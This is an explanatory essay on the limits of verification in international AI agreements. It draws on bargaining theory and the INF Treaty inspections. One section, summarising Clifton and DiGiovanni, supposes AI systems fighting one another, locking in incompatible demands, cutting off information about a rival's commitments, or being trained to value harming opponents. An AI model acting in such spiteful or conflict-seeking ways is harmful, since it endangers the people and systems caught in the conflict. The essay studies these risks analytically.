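# The limits of verification in international AI agreements when a party prefers conflict

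## How preferences limit what verification can do

In an international AI agreement, states make promises to each other about how they will develop or use artificial intelligence. Two states might promise to keep every training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) below a certain size, or to put their most capable systems under joint oversight. Each will want to know whether the other is keeping its promises. Monitoring means gathering evidence about this through inspections, sensors, declared records or intelligence, and verification is the judgement a state makes from that evidence.

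Verification addresses only one reason for refusing an agreement, the fear that the other side will cheat. Suppose two governments are weighing a cap on training runs. One would accept the cap if it could be sure that its rival was complying too. The rival expects to win an unrestricted race and would reject the cap even with a guarantee that everyone would honour it. Inspectors can give the first government the assurance it needs, but they can't give the rival a reason to accept.

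"Conflict" here means whatever happens when the parties fail to agree. For AI, that could be an unrestricted race, sabotage of a rival's data centres, or war. A government may dread one of these and be content with another. The tools for analysing such preferences come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Political scientists developed these tools for arms control, trade and war.

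### Four outcomes and four orderings

In the simplest model, each of two states chooses whether to restrain itself. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, used this model to ask why states sometimes cooperate even though no world government can enforce their promises. Each state faces four possible outcomes: it cheats while the other keeps the deal, both restrain themselves, neither does, or it restrains itself while the other cheats. A state's ranking of these outcomes is its preference ordering, and four orderings matter most.

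| Situation | Ranking, from best to worst | Better of the two shared outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cheating alone, mutual restraint, mutual conflict, restraining alone | mutual restraint |
| Stag Hunt | mutual restraint, cheating alone, mutual conflict, restraining alone | mutual restraint |
| Chicken | cheating alone, mutual restraint, restraining alone, mutual conflict | mutual restraint |
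| Deadlock (usual form) | cheating alone, mutual conflict, mutual restraint, restraining alone | mutual conflict |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects in separate cells each choose whether to confess. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence, and if both confess, both get a moderate one. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a very long term. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, this argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Two states in this position can therefore end up in an arms race without any misunderstanding between them.

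In the Stag Hunt, a group of hunters has surrounded a stag. If they all hold their places, they eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and those who stayed get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so the only motive for leaving is the suspicion that someone else is about to leave. In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is the worst result for both.

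Oye uses the term Deadlock for any situation in which at least one state prefers mutual conflict to mutual restraint. If the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred an arms race to arms control, he wrote, conflict between them was inevitable, and it made no sense to talk of cooperation. He also cited the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to check for Deadlock before asking why the parties to a conflict missed a shared interest. Wagner had argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. The choice of model matters because an analyst who assumes a Prisoner's Dilemma is already inclined to see better monitoring as the remedy.

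### What perfect verification removes

If monitoring were perfect, each state would see the other's cheating the moment it started and respond at once by dropping its own restraint. Neither state could then cheat for any length of time while the other stayed restrained, so each would only have to compare restraint on both sides with restraint on neither. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, expressed this through a detection lag, the time before the other side can notice a violation and respond. When the lag is zero, a state gains nothing in the short run by breaking its word, so there is no enforcement problem.

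Each state then compares only two outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, it prefers restraint and accepts the agreement. In Deadlock, it prefers conflict and refuses, even though it knows the other side would have kept the deal.

Real monitoring does have a lag, and Fearon's model gives a formula for how long a lag an agreement can survive. Let z be what a state earns per year while both sides keep the deal, a what it earns per year while it cheats and the other side hasn't noticed, c the yearly cost of mutual conflict, and r the yearly rate at which the state discounts the future. A state that keeps the deal earns z indefinitely. A state that cheats earns a for a lag of Δ years and then pays c every year afterwards, because in this version of the model one detected violation ends cooperation for good. Keeping the deal is the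 better choice when

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

An agreement holds if this is true for both states. For example, with invented values of a = 2, z = 0.5, c = 0.5 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, cheating becomes worthwhile only if the lag exceeds about five years. When the reward for cheating is larger, rivals have to detect it faster. If a rises to 10, the limit falls to about one year.

The same formula shows why monitoring cannot help in Deadlock, although Fearon's assumptions exclude that case. A state in Deadlock does worse under mutual restraint than under mutual conflict, so z is less than −c. The fraction in the brackets is then less than one, and its logarithm is negative. A lag can't be negative, so no monitoring system, however fast, meets the condition.

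The assumption requires not only fast detection but also a victim that is willing and able to respond. In Chicken, a state that catches its rival cheating would still rather tolerate it than bring on mutual conflict, so the rival may cheat openly. Oye therefore argues that the value of tit-for-tat in Chicken depends on whether the other side believes the threat. He adds that governments can lack the control they need to reciprocate. For instance, arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even in return for a rival's restraint. The response must also be able to undo the harm. If a few weeks of secret training gave one side a lead that no later effort could close, monitoring that took a few months to detect it would be of little use.

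### The bargaining range

Fearon argued in a 1998 article that there are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, and that the parties must bargain over which one to adopt before anyone can enforce it. A model with four outcomes omits this bargaining because it treats "mutual restraint" as a single agreement to take or leave. A cap on AI training, for example, could be set at many different levels, exempt some uses, or come with shared access to models or a concession on trade. A state that prefers an unrestricted race to one of these packages might still prefer another package to the race.

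In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) used the variety of possible deals to argue against a familiar account of war, in which two states fight because each expects to gain more than it loses. He starts from the premise that war costs both sides something. Both would therefore have been better off adopting whatever settlement the fighting eventually produces at the start and avoiding the cost of war, so a good explanation has to include what stopped them.

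His example is a negotiation over $100. Two parties can keep the money if they agree how to split it. Either can instead choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each party. This is each party's reservation value, the least it will accept in an agreement. Any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

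Uneven odds don't change the conclusion. If one party has a 70 per cent chance of victory, its reservation value rises to $50 and the other's falls to $10. Any split that gives the stronger party between $50 and $90 is then better for both than fighting. The stronger party gets more, but the range is still $40 wide, which is the sum of the two parties' costs of fighting. This $40 is the surplus, the amount they jointly save by agreeing.

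The general version represents the disputed issue as a line from 0 to 1, where state A prefers outcomes near 1 and state B prefers outcomes near 0. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs A cA and B cB, each measured relative to how much that state values the prize, so a state that cares little about the prize has a high cost even if it expects little damage. A expects p − cA from war and will accept any outcome x above that. B expects 1 − p − cB from war and receives 1 − x from a settlement, so it will accept any x below p + cB. The bargaining range therefore runs from p − cA to p + cB. As long as both costs are positive, this range contains settlements that both states prefer to war.

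### Why Fearon thinks true deadlock is rare

A state's refusal of one deal is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse others. Fearon called it a common mistake to think that rational states can be deadlocked, with no possible agreement that both would prefer to war. This seems to conflict with the advice to consider Deadlock first. Oye places a superpower that prefers an arms race to arms control in Deadlock, and the analysis stops there. Fearon would ask which arms control treaty its rival had proposed and what else the deal could include. The two positions are easier to reconcile if "mutual restraint" in the four-outcome model means one particular treaty. States may often be deadlocked over a particular treaty, but far less often over every possible treaty.

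Fearon's proof depends on three assumptions. One is that there is a true probability that a given side would win, and that the states know such a probability exists even if their estimates of it differ. If each party to the $100 negotiation feels certain of victory, each values the fight at $80 and no split will satisfy both. Fearon replies that rational states should see that they cannot both be right, and so should know that an acceptable deal exists. This seems right, but it doesn't help them find the deal.

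Fearon also assumes that leaders would rather take half of what is at stake than an even chance of all or nothing. A leader who prefers the gamble, as a compulsive gambler would, breaks this assumption, and Fearon allows that Hitler may have been such a leader.

The last assumption is that the parties can divide the issue finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. Some disputes look impossible to divide, such as the quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon answers that states can usually add money or link the dispute to other issues, and that they could in principle take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. He concedes that nobody would have proposed alternating kings in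 Madrid, but he attributes this to convention and domestic politics rather than to the nature of the issue. That distinction may not help a negotiator, because a deal that would bring down the government that signs it is not feasible in practice.

The model also includes no cost for keeping the peace. When that cost is high, as it was for containing Iraq in the 1990s, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war can shrink or disappear.

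Fearon makes one explicit exception, for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. But this enjoyment rules out agreement only when the state's net gain from fighting exceeds what the fight costs the other side. Suppose one party to the $100 negotiation likes fighting so much that a fight leaves it $10 better off on balance, instead of costing it $20. It now expects $60 from fighting, and the other party still expects $30. The total is $90, so the second party can still buy the first one off. If the fight instead leaves the first party $30 better off, the reservation values add up to $110 and the bargaining range is empty.

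### Private information and commitment problems

If a bargaining range nearly always exists, something else must explain why wars happen. Fearon finds two explanations convincing, and both can apply to states that would each prefer some deal to war.

Private information is what one party knows about its own strength or resolve and the other doesn't. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, give an example of how it can prevent a bargain. Country A is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only A knows which. A strong A wins a war with probability 3/4 and a weak A with probability 1/4. To be certain of peace, country B must offer what a strong A would demand, which is three quarters of the total minus the cost of war. But a weak A can pretend to be strong and collect the same offer. The offer leaves B with a quarter plus the cost of war, while B can expect a half minus that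 cost if it fights. If war costs each side less than an eighth of the total, B would rather fight than make the offer that guarantees peace.

A cannot prove how strong it is just by saying so, because a weak A would say the same thing. Fearon illustrates this with July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was certain to be "some blustering" in St Petersburg. German leaders knew that Russia had reason to talk tough whether or not it meant to fight.

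A state that could prove its strength sometimes has good reason not to. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia was almost certain it could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and had used it to plan its attack. Explaining the plan might have persuaded the Russians to compromise, but it would also have helped them counter it.

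A commitment problem arises when a party cannot convince others that it will keep a promise it will later have reason to break. This can happen even when no party has secrets. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer peace to a gunfight. Both want a truce, but without a sheriff they may not get one, because neither can trust the other to keep it. The usual solution is to threaten retaliation in later rounds, but that fails here because a gunslinger who has been shot cannot retaliate.

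States face the same difficulty when attacking first brings a large advantage. Let pf be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and ps its chance if B does. A settlement is self-enforcing only if both sides get more from it than from a surprise attack, which requires pf − ps to be smaller than cA + cB. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever strikes first wins three times out of four. Each side then expects $55 from a surprise attack, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Both still prefer some splits to war, but neither can count on the other to respect them. Fearon doubts that the problem is often so extreme. The European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914, and he thinks that first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of self-enforcing settlements and so make other causes of war more dangerous. Shifts in power also produce a commitment problem,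 since a rising state cannot bind itself now to what it will do once it is stronger.

Jackson and Morelli point out that fighting reveals which side is stronger, so a war that began over private information can end in a settlement once that is clear. If the war began because neither side could trust the other's promises, it may go on until one of them wins or the losses become unbearable.

### Three meanings of "prefers conflict"

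When officials or analysts say that a government prefers conflict to an agreement, they may mean that it dislikes the deal on offer, doubts that others would keep it, or would refuse any deal. These problems need different remedies.

More inspectors will not persuade a government to accept terms it dislikes, and the prospect of a well-enforced treaty may even make it hold out longer for different ones. In Fearon's 1998 model, a long time horizon makes an agreement easier to enforce but slower to negotiate. If the agreement will last a long time, the difference between a good version and a bad one matters more, so each side has more reason to hold out for the version it prefers. When the model produces any delay, halving the rate at which states discount the future doubles the expected time before they agree.

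Verification addresses the problem of a government that would accept a deal's terms but doubts that others would keep them. Such a government may look entirely uncooperative from outside. Fearon argues that states have no incentive to negotiate seriously when they expect that no agreement could be enforced, so they either stay away from the table or sign without meaning it. An absence of serious talks therefore doesn't prove that anyone is in Deadlock, and a new monitoring technology could make such a government willing to negotiate. Satellites did something like this for arms control by allowing treaties that nobody could have checked before. Verification still has limits here, because monitoring shows what a state is doing now, and the government may worry about what that state will do in ten years, when it is stronger.

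A government is in Deadlock in the full sense if it prefers conflict to every feasible deal, even one that everyone would keep. Jackson and Morelli describe leaders who cannot be bargained with, even when fully enforceable agreements are available, because their goal is incompatible with another population's well-being or autonomy. Their example is leaders who believe they act only as the channel of a higher being. They also warn against concluding too quickly that a leader is like this. The Thirty Years' War had strong religious motives, yet it ended in a complicated, self-sustaining settlement over territory and autonomy. If a government does prefer conflict to every feasible deal, agreement has to wait until something changes how it values conflict or peace. Oye notes that such changes do happen and that governments can sometimes cause them, for example by buying defensive weapons instead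 of offensive ones.

These governments are hard to tell apart because outsiders see a refusal in each case. A government that wants better terms has an incentive to claim that it would reject any terms. One that wants no agreement may complain about inspections, since that sounds more reasonable. The most informative test is probably to change one part of the offer at a time. If better terms change the answer, the dispute was about terms, and if stronger monitoring changes it, the dispute was about trust. If a party rejects an offer that combines generous terms with strong monitoring, that is some evidence of Deadlock, though the party could still be holding out for more.

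### Which causes of conflict disclosure can cure

Clifton's more recent *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies this theory to AI systems and asks why highly capable ones would ever fight one another. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's.) It extends Fearon's account to four causes of conflict: private information, inability to commit, miscoordination and conflict-prone preferences. The logic applies to any rational parties, including states, but some of the remedies depend on things only software can do.

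Most of the remedies involve disclosure, which Clifton uses to mean proving one's strength, intentions or commitments to the other side. Treaty verification is narrower because it checks whether a party is keeping its promises. An inspector who confirms that a state has respected a cap on training runs has learned little about how willing that state is to go to war.

Disclosure most directly addresses conflict caused by private information. Clifton cites results from economics in which everyone discloses everything simply because proof is possible. The strongest party proves its strength, then the next strongest does the same to avoid being grouped with the weak, and this continues until staying silent signals weakness. The argument fails when the proof would also expose a vulnerability, which was Japan's difficulty in 1904. Clifton proposes conditional disclosure for such cases. One party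 reveals its strength and the secret technology behind it, on condition that the other has committed not to exploit the secret. The two then settle the dispute by a lottery with the same odds as a war, but without the harm. AI systems might manage this by letting copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. Governments can't copy themselves, so they would need a trusted intermediary or an instrument that reveals one fact and conceals the rest.

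Disclosure helps less when a party is unable to commit, because it can show that a commitment exists but can't create one. Clifton suggests that AI systems could create one by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty. But he cautions that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they could redesign themselves to be trustworthy, and that a system that stopped to make itself transparent might fall behind a rival that didn't. Partial progress could make matters worse, because a party that can commit to keeping a promise can also commit to carrying out a threat.

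Miscoordination seems to be the most important addition to Fearon's list for AI. Two parties may each commit to a minimum demand before learning what the other has committed to, and the demands may be incompatible, however credible the commitments are. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) illustrates this by assuming away both of Fearon's causes. Its two AI agents have no private information in Fearon's sense, and all their commitments are fully credible. One can still lock in a demand for 50 per cent of a resource while the other locks in a demand for 70 per cent. Each then does what it said it would do if bargaining failed, which may be to fight. An agent may even choose to stop receiving information about the other's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. Disclosure helps if it comes before the commitments are final, but after that it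 only tells the parties that they will clash. Clifton suggests that the parties commit, as a fallback, to try another round of bargaining if their first demands prove incompatible.

Conflict-prone preferences are the cause of conflict that disclosure cannot remove. Clifton's examples are spite, where a party values harm to the other for its own sake; unforgivingness, where it would rather punish the other indefinitely than settle for less than it wanted; and a liking for risk. He thinks it quite unlikely that any party has these preferences so strongly that conflict has no downside for it. He worries more about milder versions, because they shrink the set of deals that both parties prefer to conflict, so the other three problems can more easily prevent agreement. Disclosure might show a rival that its opponent is spiteful, but it would not make the opponent less spiteful. For AI systems,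 Clifton proposes acting much earlier, during training. If developers select a system for outscoring its opponents, whatever its own score, it has a reason to sacrifice some of its own performance to damage theirs. He suggests finding the training environments that reward this and removing them.

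## The 1987 missile treaty: inspections when both sides wanted limits

On 8 December 1987, US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The two countries agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors onto their territory to check. At the ceremony Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust but verify", and Gorbachev drew laughter by complaining that Reagan repeated it at every meeting (The World, *As landmark nuclear treaty fades, its Cold War authors ask 'What next?'*, 2019).

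The two countries had already negotiated over these missiles from 1981 to 1983 and failed to agree. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use the two rounds of talks to test a theory of when states will accept inspectors. The rounds may also differ in whether both sides wanted limits. Both did by 1987, so inspections could make an agreement possible, but it is much less clear that both did in 1983.

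### Why the first talks failed

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its ageing medium-range missiles with the SS-20. The old missiles each carried one warhead, and NATO could hope to destroy them before launch because they took a long time to prepare for firing and generally stayed in one place. The SS-20 carried three warheads and had a mobile launcher. The United States had no equivalent and thought its existing forces were enough to deter an attack, but its European allies were worried. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), NATO responded in 1979 with a "dual-track" decision to accept new American missiles in Europe and support American efforts to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union.

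Talks began in November 1981. The United States proposed that both sides give up these missiles, but was prepared to accept a limited number if it was equal for both. The Soviet missiles were already in place. The American ones had yet to arrive, and the five European countries that had agreed to host them had strong anti-nuclear movements. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) reports that most analysts thought Moscow had little interest in a solution at this stage, because it hoped that public opposition would stop the American deployments. The Soviet Union would then have kept its SS-20s and faced no new missiles, a better outcome for it than any treaty the United States would have signed.

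American motives were mixed too. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that hawkish administrations sometimes have to appear to pursue arms control to get Congress to fund new weapons. He says this was one reason Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, persuaded Reagan to propose zero missiles in 1981.

The protests did not stop the deployments, and the Soviet Union broke off the talks when the first American missiles reached Europe in late 1983. Better inspections probably would not have saved the talks, because Soviet leaders had expected to do better without an agreement than with one.

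### What had changed by 1987

Once the American missiles were in Europe, Soviet leaders could no longer hope to keep their own missiles and face none in return. The Pershing II, one of the two new American types, could reach targets in Moscow so quickly that it undermined early warning. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union came to prefer trading away its own missiles to living with that threat. It would now accept less in a deal than before, which widened the range of agreements acceptable to both sides.

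The leaders' aims had changed as well. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and questioned the Soviet Union's high military spending when its economy was in such trouble. In his second term, Reagan showed more interest in serious reductions. Both countries also kept their long-range nuclear arsenals, which Bohlen and colleagues call "strategic insurance". With thousands of other warheads left, each government could safely give up one class of missile and had less to fear from a few missiles the other side might hide.

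Talks resumed in 1985. When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986, they agreed that each side could keep missiles carrying no more than 100 warheads in total, none of them in Europe. The Soviet Union also accepted intrusive on-site verification in principle at that meeting, according to the treaty history hosted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). In February 1987 the Soviet Union said it was ready to sign a separate treaty on these missiles. Within a week the United States presented a draft with detailed proposals for verification, and the two sides later lowered the limit from 100 warheads to zero.

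### What the inspectors could visit, and what they found

According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, American teams of ten could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany in the 60 days from 1 July 1988. Soviet teams could visit 31 sites in the United States and five West European countries. During the first full year, the two countries had the right to carry out more than 340 inspections between them. By comparison, the 35 states that had agreed in 1986 to let one another observe large military exercises held five inspections under that agreement in 1987.

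The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection. In 1988, baseline inspections established how many missiles each side had and where it kept them. Elimination inspections let each side watch the other destroy its missiles, and closeout inspections checked that a site had stopped handling them. Inspectors could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Each country could also station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at the gates of one factory. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where Soviet workers had assembled SS-20s, and the Soviets went to a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

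Inspection at Votkinsk was technically difficult because the factory still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20 from the outside and had an identical first stage. American inspectors could have told the two apart by opening every canister that left the factory, but they would then have learned far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union was willing to reveal. Instead, an X-ray scanner at the gate measured the second stage, where the missiles' dimensions differed. Coe and Vaynman explain that the scanner could identify an SS-20 without exposing the technical details of the SS-25.

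By the end of the three-year elimination period, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, and an American and a Soviet team chief signed the inspection report together. But Soviet officials accused the Americans at Votkinsk of collecting scanner images a few centimetres larger than the rules allowed. The Soviets were still watching what the scanner might reveal about the SS-25.

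### SALT I: a treaty without inspectors

The two countries had reached an earlier agreement without inspectors. In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced limits on long-range missile launchers. These were underground silos and submarines, which satellites could photograph, so each side checked the other from orbit.

A similar proposal had failed in 1964, when the United States suggested freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials did not really want them either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about the design of American warheads and how they got past missile defences. Yet the officials also thought they could not verify a freeze without inspectors.

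Satellites removed the need for inspectors, but they could reliably count only silos, not the missiles themselves. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, so spare missiles in storage would not count toward the limit.

Better monitoring probably wasn't the only reason SALT I succeeded. In 1964 the Soviet Union had fewer weapons than the United States, and a freeze would have kept it behind. Coe and Vaynman mention this in a footnote, but it matters for their comparison because the Soviet Union had a reason to reject the terms of a freeze even with perfect monitoring.

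Satellites could not do the same job for the INF Treaty, because crews could move the missiles at night on mobile launchers, which were far easier to hide than silos. Without inspectors, neither side could be confident that the other had destroyed every missile or that it wasn't making new ones.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman extend Fearon's puzzle about war to arms races. Rivals could save money by avoiding these too, but they rarely do. They may fear that the other side would cheat on an agreement, but a state can ease that fear by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states so often refuse inspections.

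In their model, an arming state may build new weapons and a monitoring state wants to prevent this. They show in an appendix that similar results hold when each state plays both roles. In every round, the two states divide something worth 1, and each values the next round at δ times the present one, where δ is less than 1. With δ = 0.9, the whole stream of rounds is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Each round goes as follows:

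1. The monitoring state offers a division or starts a conflict. In the model, conflict can mean a war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms race.
2. The arming state decides whether to let monitors in, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, the arming state decides in secret whether to work on new weapons. This costs k and succeeds within the round with probability λ.
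4. If the work succeeds, everyone finds out at once. If it fails, the monitoring state still detects the attempt with probability τ.

The chance of detecting cheating, τ, depends on access. Spies, satellites and intercepted messages give some chance of detection even when a state allows no inspectors, and inspectors raise that chance. In the model, monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. If false alarms were common, a deal would be harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even when it had complied.

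Without a deal, the arming state works on weapons whenever it can, and the monitoring state either tolerates this or starts a conflict. Under a deal, the arming state stops and the monitoring state offers it a larger share. If either side catches the other breaking the deal, both go back to acting as they would without one.

The arming state compares keeping the deal with cheating for a round. Let V be what it expects to receive if it is caught and punished, and W what it expects once it is newly armed. Let S be the surplus, which is the total value minus what both sides expect if the deal collapses. The monitoring state can offer the arming state at most V + S, since anything more would leave the monitoring state better off without the deal. The value of keeping such a deal from the next round onwards is

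δ(V + S)

and the value of cheating for one round and then returning to compliance is

−k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)(τV + (1 − τ)(V + S))]

The second expression lists what can happen. The cheat pays k. With probability λ its work succeeds and it gets W. If the work fails, the cheat gets V if it is caught, and otherwise it still has the deal. Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

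The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new weapons minus the cost of working on them. The left side is the surplus multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the new weapons appear or because the monitoring state detects the attempt. This inequality is the condition for a deal without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman use the term "transparency requirement" for the minimum chance of detection that satisfies it.

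### How much detection a deal needs

Suppose that δ = 0.9, λ = 0.05, k = 0.1, W = 8 and V = 4. These numbers are invented, but they show how the condition works. The temptation to cheat is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × (8 − 4) = 0.08. If the surplus is 0.5, the condition becomes

0.45 × (0.05 + 0.95τ) ≥ 0.08

and τ must be at least 0.13. The monitoring state needs about a 13 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt in any given round. If the surplus falls to 0.1, the same calculation gives about 88 per cent.

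| Surplus S (total value 10) | Chance of detection needed in each round |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | about 13% |
| 0.2 | about 42% |
| 0.1 | about 88% |
| 0.05 | even 100% is too little with these numbers |
| 0 or less | no level is enough |

A 13 per cent chance of detection is a modest requirement, since a state that kept cheating would have a better than one in four chance of completing its weapons before anyone caught it. The deal still holds because the state has so much to lose.

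The necessary chance of detection also depends on how fast the state can arm. If λ doubles to 0.1 while the surplus stays at 0.5, the necessary chance rises from 13 to about 53 per cent. A smaller gap between W and V lowers it. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state skilled in nuclear technology. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one extra weapon changes much less when the state already has a hundred.

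A surplus of 0.05 fails because detection, even if certain, comes at the end of a round, and by then the state has had a 5 per cent chance of success. Coe and Vaynman assume that rounds are short enough to make this head start negligible, in which case detection can protect any positive surplus.

Shorter rounds cannot help when the surplus is zero or negative, because the left side of the condition is then zero or less for every value of τ, while the temptation to cheat stays above zero. With a surplus of zero, the arming state expects 4 if the deal collapses and the monitoring state expects 6, which together make up the whole 10, so nothing is left to reward compliance. With a negative surplus, the bargaining range is empty. This is an extension of Coe and Vaynman's model, not one of their results, because they assume that conflict always destroys some value. It applies when the amounts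 two states expect from conflict add up to at least as much as they could share in peace.

### When inspectors learn too much

If spies and satellites do not meet the transparency requirement, the arming state can let in inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if the inspectors learned only whether the state was keeping the deal, a deal would always be possible, no matter how fast the state could arm or how slowly its rival could respond. The rival would be no more exposed under the deal than without one, and both sides would avoid the losses from arming and conflict. Coe and Vaynman add that neither side would need to trust the other, so reassurance, meaning sacrifices a state makes to show that it does not seek to exploit others, would be unnecessary.

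In practice, inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. That knowledge makes conflict more attractive to the monitoring state, and if it becomes attractive enough, that state will break the deal itself. The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal enough to cause this.

The requirement is tight in the worked example. With a surplus of 0.5, the monitoring state expects 10 − 4 − 0.5 = 5.5 from conflict before any inspectors arrive. The arming state can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 4) = 3.68 to it. Because the benefits of staying in the deal begin a round later, the deal must be worth at least 3.68/0.9, or about 4.09, to match that. This leaves the monitoring state with at most 5.91. If what the inspectors learn raises the value it expects from conflict above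 5.91, no division will keep both states in the deal.

More access for inspectors makes cheating easier to detect but may also reveal more secrets, a tension Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. Some level of access satisfies both sides when the trade-off is mild, but when it is severe, any inspection thorough enough to reassure the monitoring state is too dangerous for the arming state.

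The risk that inspections will expose a state's secrets depends partly on the weapon. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large plants. To check a ban on turning existing material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases for a small activity that looks like ordinary explosives testing. The risk also depends on what else the state keeps at the same sites. AI data centres present the same difficulty, because the computers that inspectors want to check may also hold commercial and military secrets. Secretive governments have more to lose from a visit because outsiders know less about them. In principle, a neutral inspector could report only whether a state had complied, but both sides would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that no spies had joined the team.

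### Testing the model on the missile talks

Coe and Vaynman apply the theory to several cases, including Iraq, where inspections did not prevent the 2003 war. The INF talks are the case where they expect inspections to succeed. They argue that the trade-off looked severe in the first round of talks and mild in the second.

According to their account, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the first round. The Soviet Union refused because it thought inspectors would use the visits to study its weapons. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes at American factories. The CIA recommended doing without on-site inspections altogether. Critics in Washington called the plan "Fruit Loops" because in theory it would have let Soviet inspectors into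 the factory that made the breakfast cereal.

In the second round, the Americans developed narrower inspections. Sandia National Laboratories built a full-scale site to test equipment for monitoring factory gates, and the United States proposed permanent access to only one production facility. Everyone understood that this plan would let the Soviet Union hide some violations. In the model's terms, the Americans accepted a lower τ because it still seemed high enough to deter cheating that mattered, and in return they exposed fewer of their own secrets.

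Soviet officials also changed their minds. In August 1986 the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe. General Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreign inspectors would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him. By 1987 the Soviet negotiators were offering inspections inside missile factories, while the Americans were asking only to watch the gates.

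The evidence is strongest for the second round. Less than a month before the signing, senior officials had settled the other terms but were still arguing about verification, and the United States was trying to keep some of its own sites off the list. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, later described nearly the same problem as the model does. He wrote that trying to be almost certain of detecting Soviet cheating could have put American defence secrets at unacceptable risk.

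The evidence for the first round is weaker. Much of what Coe and Vaynman cite to show American alarm about inspections dates from 1987, when an agreement was close and the Soviet Union might accept inspections. They acknowledge that American officials had little need to study the risks while they expected Moscow to refuse, and that some American inspection proposals were insincere. Bohlen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the failure in 1983, that the Soviet Union was waiting for protesters to stop the American deployments.

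The two accounts are compatible if each applies to a different stage. The deployments and Gorbachev's priorities seem to explain why both sides wanted a treaty by 1987. The trade-off explains why they still had to work so hard on the inspections, and why they settled for a scanner at a factory gate and a fixed list of sites. If Soviet leaders had still expected to keep the SS-20s without facing American missiles in return, there would have been no treaty to verify.

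### The argument from domestic politics

Many writers on arms control blame its failures on domestic politics. An American president needs two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Perkovich writes that this usually requires the military's support, which administrations often win by funding other weapons. He argues that agreement becomes impossible when leaders expect to lose more at home from a compromise with a foreign rival than they gain from it.

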